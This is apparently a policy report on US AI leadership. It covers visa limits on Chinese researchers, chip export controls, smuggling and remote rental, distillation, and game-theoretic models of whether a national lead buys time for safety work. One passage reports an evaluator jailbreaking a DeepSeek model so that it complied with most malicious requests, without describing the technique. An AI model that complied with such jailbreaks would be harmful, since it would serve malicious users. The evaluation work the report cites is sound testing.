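From 2018, the US government proposed or imposed limits on Chinese students, and prosecutors brought several high-profile cases against Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. They also cite studies showing that many more Chinese-origin researchers across many disciplines left the United States for China during these years.

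The timing is consistent with investigations driving people out, but it doesn't prove that they did. During the same years, both countries restricted travel because of COVID-19, and Chinese companies began to offer frontier work that had hardly existed there before. Isolating the effect of the investigations would require comparing Chinese scientists with similar foreign scientists who faced the same pandemic and job market but not the same suspicion. Carnegie's retention rate suggests that if the investigations did cause departures, they affected established AI researchers less than scientists in other fields.

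Suspicion may do more to keep out people who have not yet arrived. The Economist reported that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Some established researchers also change employers without leaving the country. Metz and Tan report that Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

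### What China and other countries offer

China has recruited scientists from abroad as a national strategy since it launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. Local governments compete with schemes of their own, such as Shenzhen's Peacock Plan, according to *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI. The Economist reports that a newer national scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Economic Innovation Group reports that since August 2025 the Chinese government has also encouraged companies to attract AI workers with shares and stock options, and has announced a visa for foreign science and technology graduates.

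These offers probably matter less than the jobs now available in China. A salary of $100,000 is modest for an American AI laboratory. Researchers who had recently moved back told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed long hours and fierce competition. Some still thought the American research environment was better.

Other countries have attracted or kept more researchers too, though on a smaller scale. MacroPolo found that Britain, South Korea and continental Europe became slightly more popular places to work between 2019 and 2022. In 2019, nearly all leading researchers with Indian first degrees worked abroad, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. According to the consultancy BCG (2026), international moves by people with doctorates, across all fields, fell by 19 per cent in a year, and English-speaking countries lost ground to continental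 Europe. Some of the people who no longer go to the United States may therefore be staying at home.

### What happens when companies cannot get visas?

When the H-1B visa cap fell sharply in 2004, economists could compare companies that had depended heavily on these visas with companies that had not. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, linked visa records to data on the foreign operations of US multinationals. The dependent companies increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 per cent more than the others, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). For every visa the government rejected, companies hired 0.4 people abroad on average, and those with the largest international operations hired 0.9.

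Glennon's study shows where companies hire, but not what happens to their inventions. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) used the H-1B visa lottery to study inventions, matching lottery records to tax data and patents. Because chance decides which companies get a visa, winners and losers should be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them is probably due to the visa. The 2015 version used the lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007 and followed companies' patents for up to eight years.

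Doran and colleagues found that an extra H-1B visa had at most a modest effect on a company's patenting, and the effect was not statistically significant. Each extra visa also displaced about 1.5 other workers at the company. Companies that hire H-1B workers do grow faster and patent more, but the researchers conclude that this is because those companies differ from others in ways besides hiring H-1B workers.

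Two other studies find much larger contributions from immigrants. *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (Moser and San, 2020) examines the quotas of the 1920s, which cut immigration from eastern and southern Europe far more than from northern and western Europe. After the quotas, American scientists' patenting fell sharply in the fields where eastern and southern European scientists had worked in the United States, relative to other fields. American-born scientists also patented less. The country therefore seems to have lost both the missing scientists' own inventions and the help they would have given their colleagues.

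*The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) estimates that immigrants were 16 per cent of American inventors between 1990 and 2016 but accounted for about 36 per cent of innovation. Most of that 36 per cent comes from their effect on other people's work. Bernstein and colleagues measured this effect by tracking how much less people patented after a collaborator died early. The decline was greater when that collaborator was an immigrant.

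### Why the studies disagree

The four studies measure different losses. In the lottery, one company fails to get one worker while other companies can still hire from abroad. That company may find someone else, and the worker may join another American employer. A cut that applied to every company would remove many of those alternatives. Moser and San's result is closer to the effect of such a cut, although the quotas lasted for decades and affected a much smaller scientific community.

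Glennon's result may help explain why Doran and colleagues found so little effect on patents. If a company loses the lottery and hires the same engineer in its Canadian office, its patents need not fall. The 36 per cent estimated by Bernstein and colleagues measures what immigrants contributed, not what would have been lost without them, since other people might have done some of the work.

The workers in the lottery study also differ from leading AI researchers. Economic Innovation Group identified only about 1 per cent of H-1B approvals in fiscal 2024 as AI jobs, and the share was probably smaller in the mid-2000s. An average over all H-1B workers could hide a large effect from a few exceptional researchers. The lottery study is the best designed of the four for measuring the effect of one ordinary visa, but it is weak evidence about a policy that would keep leading AI researchers out of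 every American laboratory.

Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI. According to Stanford HAI, China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12 per cent, yet American models are ahead. Patent citations are more consistent with that lead. Patents from the United States attracted 52 per cent of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, although inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

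Conference papers have a similar weakness. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported that mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the contributions from the top 50 institutions at another leading AI conference, ICLR, in April 2026. Chinese academics have strong career reasons to publish there, whereas American laboratories increasingly keep their best methods secret. Stanford HAI found that companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, even as their share of notable models grew. Patent and paper counts would therefore show little of the loss if a frontier laboratory couldn't hire the people it wanted.

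### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek's models suggest that a country can get close to the frontier without training many of its researchers in the United States. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the careers of 201 of the people named on the company's first five papers. Of these, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, but 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

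An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, including the one on DeepSeek V4. The number of authors rose from 223 to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 who had been affiliated with an American institution were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, so counting authors may understate the contribution of American training.

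Some of these American affiliations probably belong to other people with the same names. Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, a catalogue that matches papers to authors' names, and their list includes Boston Children's Hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. Such mistakes would usually credit researchers with foreign experience they don't have, so the true share of home-trained staff is probably above half. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China.

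The Hoover Institution also concludes that the United States fails to retain the researchers it trains, noting that most DeepSeek authors who had been there returned to China. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so nearly everyone in the sample had chosen to work for a Chinese employer. Such a sample would include many returnees even if most Chinese researchers stayed in America. The Carnegie study is better evidence on retention because it sampled people in the United States and then tracked where they went.

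The finding about home-trained staff is stronger. It means refusing visas to Chinese researchers would not stop China from building advanced models, and might give it more people to build them. But it doesn't show that home-trained researchers could take the lead. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier when CAISI tested it, and DeepSeek's researchers could learn from methods that American laboratories had already published.

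### Do computing power and money matter more than people?

Researchers can do frontier work only where they have access to enough chips, and American companies own most of those chips. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Fortune. These figures exclude Chinese state spending, but the gap is still very large. A researcher can change countries within months, whereas a large data centre takes years to build and cannot move.

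The talent figures give this view some support. According to The Economist, about 37 per cent of leading AI researchers worked for Chinese organisations in 2025 and 32 per cent for American ones. Yet China's best models were months behind, when they should have been ahead or at least level if the number of researchers decided who led. Conference authors are an imperfect sample, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, China seems to lack chips more than researchers (the next section deals with export controls).

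However, investors fund AI companies largely because of the people who run them, and about two-thirds of the top American AI companies have an immigrant founder. Keeping such people out could eventually reduce the investment that is supposed to make up for their absence. Computing power and money will probably keep the most capable AI in the United States for the next few years, but the supply of researchers matters more over a decade or longer.

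### Where the work would go

If the United States keeps a researcher out, they might work for an American company abroad, join a foreign rival or never do comparable work. Each outcome would have a different effect on how concentrated AI development is in the United States.

The largest companies would often move abroad the jobs they couldn't fill with foreign researchers in the United States. Microsoft has long had research laboratories in China, and Google already runs much of its AI research from London. Based on Glennon's study, the most international companies would hire about 90 people abroad for every 100 visas they lost, while the average multinational would hire about 40. Few of the companies in her data resembled an AI laboratory, so these numbers are only a rough guide. A company that moved jobs abroad would still be legally based in the United States, and its computing power would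 probably stay there too, but fewer of its staff would work there.

Rivals would gain most from people at the start of their careers. A Chinese student who can't do a doctorate in the United States will probably study in China, where DeepSeek and other companies recruit many of their staff. Researchers there have fewer chips and so can run fewer experiments. ITIF therefore overstates what China would gain when it describes the contest for researchers as largely zero-sum, on the grounds that each one the United States attracts is one fewer for China. But occasionally one person matters a great deal, as Yang did for Moonshot AI.

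Some of the work would not be done at all. Glennon told the US Senate that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants, and a small company usually has no foreign office where it could employ them instead. A researcher who stays in a country without a frontier laboratory may have to work on something else. However, the lottery study suggests that companies often find another worker in the United States when one is refused. An ordinary programmer is easier to replace than one of the few people who know how to train frontier models.

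Restrictions on the scale the Trump administration has proposed would be unlikely to make another country the leader in AI soon. American companies would keep their chips, their money and most of their present staff, and could hire more people abroad. They would probably advance somewhat more slowly, and China would keep more of its graduates, so the American lead would shrink. A restriction that lasted ten years or more could do greater damage, because by then many of the people who would have led American laboratories might have built their careers in other countries.

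## How far do export controls hold foreign developers back?

China can staff its AI laboratories with researchers it trained itself, so the United States tries to hold them back mainly by restricting their hardware. US export controls have helped keep China's computing power far below the American level. They have held Chinese models back much less, because Chinese companies have found ways around the controls and learned to do more with fewer chips.

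### A supply chain with few suppliers

The controls cover AI chips above certain performance limits, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to those chips, and the machines that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides who gets a licence. Its rules also apply to products that foreign factories make with American technology, so BIS can stop China from buying an Nvidia chip that TSMC made in Taiwan.

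Restrictions like these work only if buyers can't go to another supplier. Akimitsu measured how few suppliers there are at each step of chip-making, using the same index as for AI models. A step with only one supplier scores 10,000.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three companies with 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with the whole market | 4,174 |
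| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC with about 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | ASML with 100% | 10,000 |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which print the smallest circuit patterns. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China cannot legally obtain these machines and struggles to make advanced chips at scale without them.

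Several of these suppliers are foreign, so the United States needs other governments to cooperate. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, says that the United States drew Japan and the Netherlands into the controls against their will and that both still resist parts of them.

China has the same kind of power over some raw materials. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that a price rise would hardly matter, because its effect on a chip's cost depends on gallium's share of that cost. If that share were 0.1 per cent, doubling the price of gallium would add only 0.1 per cent to the chip's cost, but losing the supply altogether could stop production.

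### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

The time needed to train a model depends on how many chips a developer has and how fast they are:

training time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Chhabra estimates that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. A training run that takes three months on 10,000 American chips would therefore take a year on 10,000 Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, which probably means developers achieve a smaller share of the chips' maximum speed.

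A chip shortage also slows the research that comes before the main training run. Developers test ideas in smaller runs, so a laboratory with fewer chips must test fewer ideas or wait longer for results. Serving users takes chips too, so a company with a popular product has less computing power left for training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need more computing power for each answer.

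### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links and could be sold in China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. In early 2025, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that Anthropic had noticed quite early that developers could train models despite the slower links.

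In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes that month's rules as intended to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. A month later, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with terms that varied by group of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

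The administration also changed its policy on particular chips. Nvidia designed the H20, which is poor for training but good for running finished models, for China under the earlier limits. The administration banned its export in April 2025. By September 2026, sellers could again apply for licences case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

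In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a stronger chip that is also good for training. The rule that followed in January 2026 capped sales to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and subjected them to a 25 per cent US tariff, among other conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

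By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. But on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

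Beijing was part of the reason, because it restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

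The newest rule concerns rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

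The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the trained parameters of some AI models.

These rules may change again. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, and it had asked Congress for a law on the subject. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore says the rule appears to expand the agency's authority, which a court might reject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no further chip restrictions on China were needed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) expects US policy to fall between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls.

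### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Researchers often measure chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its estimate of the total is higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

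Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites estimates of chip smuggling from two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Progress. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports a much higher estimate from SemiAnalysis.

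| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled into China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| CNAS, in Expansión | 2024 | 140,000 chips |
| IFP, in Expansión | 2026 | 276,000 chips |
| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025 | About $3 billion of chips, through Malaysia only |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | "Recent years" | More than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware |

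Tom's Hardware assumes 1,000 watts per chip and converts the 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer chips. The true number would be lower if SemiAnalysis's figure includes power for cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's central estimate would be about a third of all computing power in China, which implies a national total of about two million H100-equivalents.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia went on to China, and that the defendants deceived auditors with substitute servers and transferred labels. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses government, trade and company records to trace other routes to China, including purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and companies with hidden owners.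 The university purchases and Southeast Asian shipments with known prices are worth only millions of dollars, but one importer with opaque ownership, already under US scrutiny, handled $4.6 billion of chips.

### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use chips it was not allowed to buy by renting them in another country. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips make up a third, rented chips would make up perhaps another 15 to 20 per cent.

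The bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for its newest chips. If both are right, the rule would move a lot of computing power away from Chinese users without costing Nvidia much.

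In 2025, Amodei worried less about rented chips than about exported ones, because the United States could cut off access to rented chips immediately. Z.ai's alleged delays after the November rule are early evidence that cutting off access works. But a Chinese company might rent smaller numbers of chips from many separate data centres. These would be little use for one enormous training run, which needs its chips closely linked, but they could support experiments or serve users.

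### Distillation and open-weight models

A developer can save computing power through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. The company that built the stronger model has already used the computing power needed to work out how to produce good answers. Chhabra said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their lack of chips.

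It is hard to measure how much this helps. The forecast is that the American lead would be nine months if rented chips and distillation were both cut off, compared with four to eight months now. This implies that the two together shorten the lead by one to five months. Amodei told ChinaTalk that distilled models often share the mannerisms of the models they learned from, so a statistical test might detect them. Some companies also hide their models' reasoning steps, which makes copying harder.

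American open-weight models save Chinese developers even more work, because developers can download a finished model and improve it. This probably mattered more in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 was one of the leading open-weight models, than in 2026, when most of the best ones are Chinese. Amodei thinks a model's strength matters much more than whether its weights are public, and he would not want China to get a very powerful model through theft or open release.

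Releasing open-weight models may also help Chinese companies cope with a shortage of chips, because users can run the models on their own hardware. If so, the controls give these companies another reason to publish weights, and misuse is harder to prevent once a model's weights are public.

### Sixteen times the computing power, but only six months ahead

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. That lag is surprisingly short, even allowing for falling training costs. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the computing power would have to wait two years to train the same model (4 × 4 = 16). In six and a half months the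 cost only halves, which leaves an eightfold difference unexplained.

Some of the difference arises because frontier laboratories probably use only a minority of America's AI computing power, and that minority is split among several companies. Chinese developers also avoid some of the most expensive work by using distillation and published American research.

Export controls are only part of the reason China has fewer chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, so they could not have matched American spending even without controls.

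Still, there is good evidence that the controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would have provided more computing power than China's estimated total at the end of 2025. The sellers may have asked for more than they expected to deliver, but demand was clearly large. Expansión also reports that the black-market price of AI chips doubled in a few months in 2026.

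Anthropic considers access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" matters because the US government can do little about China's electricity supply or engineering talent. Chhabra notes that China added more than ten times as much electricity capacity as the United States in 2024, and it trains large numbers of its own engineers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, just as Nvidia had sales to gain when it argued for fewer controls.

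### Have the controls made China self-sufficient?

Nvidia has argued that refusing to sell chips to China creates customers for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. The Cairo Review predicted that the pressure on Chinese developers would ease as China made more of its own chips. It also argued that DeepSeek's success showed how hard it was to slow Chinese companies. It added that the United States and China already had enough computing power for at least two more generations of models.

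Huawei has not yet made up for the missing American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the figure could stay at around 1 per cent until 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030. So Amodei's 2025 prediction that they would not become comparable soon has held.

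Amodei was less accurate about the scale of evasion. He expected smugglers to get tens of thousands of chips into China, but thought controls could prevent purchases of around a million. China probably passed a million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, and smuggling alone may have provided more than half a million. But he was discussing what individual companies could obtain, and many companies share the national total.

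The critics were right that Chinese developers would keep producing strong models. They also have a point that a laboratory with few chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. Amodei accepts that DeepSeek made real innovations, but says its costs followed the trend that American companies had already set. American laboratories can also adopt the efficient methods DeepSeek publishes and run them on far more chips.

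China limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even after Washington approved the sales, which counts against Nvidia's argument. Selling China more chips would not necessarily end its drive for self-sufficiency. The controls probably made that drive more urgent, but Beijing now has its own reasons to continue.

Chinese leaders and companies still appear to need foreign technology. In April 2025, according to Chhabra, President Xi Jinping told senior officials that China had shortcomings in "basic theory and key core technologies" for AI. Expansión, using data published by Chinese companies, reports that only two of 22 notable Chinese models developed by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

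### From safety policy to containment

An essay in the Cairo Review traces the controls partly to researchers who wanted to make AI safer. They argued that controlling computing power was practical because hardware is easier to restrict than ideas. According to the essay, they first worried about misuse of AI in general, but the focus shifted to China around 2021 and 2022. The essay calls this a mistake that blocked international work on safety and ignored what China could gain from AI in medicine and other civilian fields.

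The US government's stated reasons support part of this account. BIS said its 2022 and 2023 rules were needed to keep China from buying or making advanced chips critical for military advantage. The Cairo Review counters that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. The Pentagon, however, has identified Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as having ties to the Chinese military.

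Controls designed for military reasons can still make AI safer if they delay dangerous capabilities or give American developers time to be careful. Amodei supports them partly because he hopes they will provide that time. But the controls don't require any American laboratory to test its models more thoroughly or release them later, and they restrict Chinese companies with good safety practices as much as those with poor ones.

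## Does a national lead give time for safety work?

The main argument for keeping frontier AI in one country is that a leader months ahead of its rivals can slow down and keep its lead. It could use the time to test its models, study why they misbehave and protect them from theft. A developer with a rival close behind can't pause for long without losing its lead, perhaps to someone less careful.

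For a national lead to make AI safer, it has to give the leading country's companies and government spare time, and they have to spend that time on safety. Researchers have modelled how much time a lead provides, but they can learn how companies and governments use it only by observing their behaviour.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the year in its title. In the first, the US government has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Anthropic expects this lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. Independent evaluators put the American lead at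 four to eight months in 2026, which is close to the second scenario.

Anthropic also offers evidence that the follower is less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) on a DeepSeek model, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are relevant to misuse, but they are weak evidence about which country's developers are better at preventing loss of control.

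Amodei makes a similar case in his own essays. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries (ANI, 2026). A national lead does not provide any of these by itself.

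IFP wants to extend the lead so that American companies can move computing power from automated AI research to security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). It estimates that tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines would add several months. It also cites a US industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven more months.

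*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, argues that the present US lead is already big enough for a temporary slowdown. If China came close to overtaking, American companies could speed up again.

| Who | Lead now | Lead they hope for | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least several months | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Setting rules and norms |
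| IFP | About 8 months | Over 2 years at best | Safety research, and defences against misuse |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | The present one is enough | A slowdown of up to a year or so |

### How much safety can a lead pay for?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how careful the leader of an AI race can be without losing. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

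Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D (Armstrong and colleagues write this as Δ). Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the runner-up has two options:

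- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so this is worth (1 − e) × s to the runner-up.
- It can cut corners. To win, it must set its own safety just below s − D to make up for its lower capability, so this is worth just under s − D.

The runner-up does better by cutting corners if s − D is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety at D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

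With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, that level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader kept its safety at 0.6, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4, where the runner-up gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses and so gains nothing by reducing its own safety to win.

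Doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8 and reduce the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.25 would have the same effect, so better relations between competitors can reduce the risk as much as a longer lead.

AI companies could lower enmity by pledging to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same equations to such a pledge. Suppose that, in the example above, companies pledged half their profits to causes they valued three-quarters as much as keeping the money. The effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the leader could keep its safety at 0.7. However, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins, and in practice that would have to include the Chinese companies.

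Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent if everyone knows who is ahead and 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Public tests of the gap between American and Chinese models might therefore do some harm, although a government could hardly decide how long to pause without them.

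This model leaves out a lot. It measures D in units of safety, and nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into those units. The race happens all at once, so the leader can't pause and restart, and the runner-up can't copy the leader's methods. Every team has the same level of enmity, and a disaster is equally bad for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertain capabilities, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

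The leader in this model also has no use for its advantage except to be more careful. A real company could instead use it to earn more money or get further ahead. The model is therefore good evidence that a longer lead allows a leader to be more careful, but not that the leader will choose to be.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds time and copying to the picture. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower whose monthly progress has two parts:

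follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. Near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

In the simplest version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. The time it needs to catch a halted leader is then:

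catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. For a follower six months behind, u ≈ 3.9 and δ ≈ 0.133 give a catch-up time of about 12 months. At its initial speed the follower would draw level in six months, but it slows as it catches up and covers only about 69 per cent of the distance in that time.

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project, which presents them as its own estimates, and worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, in which better AI speeds up AI research, diffusion would have to provide 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The equations therefore show how a six-month lead could give 12 months of time, but they are not independent evidence that it would, because Gan measured none of these quantities in the real world.

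The result also depends heavily on how much the follower copies. In the simple version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch a halted leader in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much computing power as the leader. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods, but they also have strong researchers trained at home, and nobody has reliably measured how much each contributes to their progress.

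A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, it could stay ahead using just under 1 per cent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But the gap would shrink, leaving less time for any later pause. A country that uses up its lead has to rebuild it before it can pause again.

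### Some limits raise the risk

Gan compares several ways for the leading country to slow down while the follower keeps racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe in each case. A country "finishes" when its AI outperforms the best human scientists in every field.

| What the leading country does | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Risk if the follower's danger continues |
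|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves capability research to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Fixes its computing power at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Sets a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Lets only older models help with AI research | 87% | 97% |

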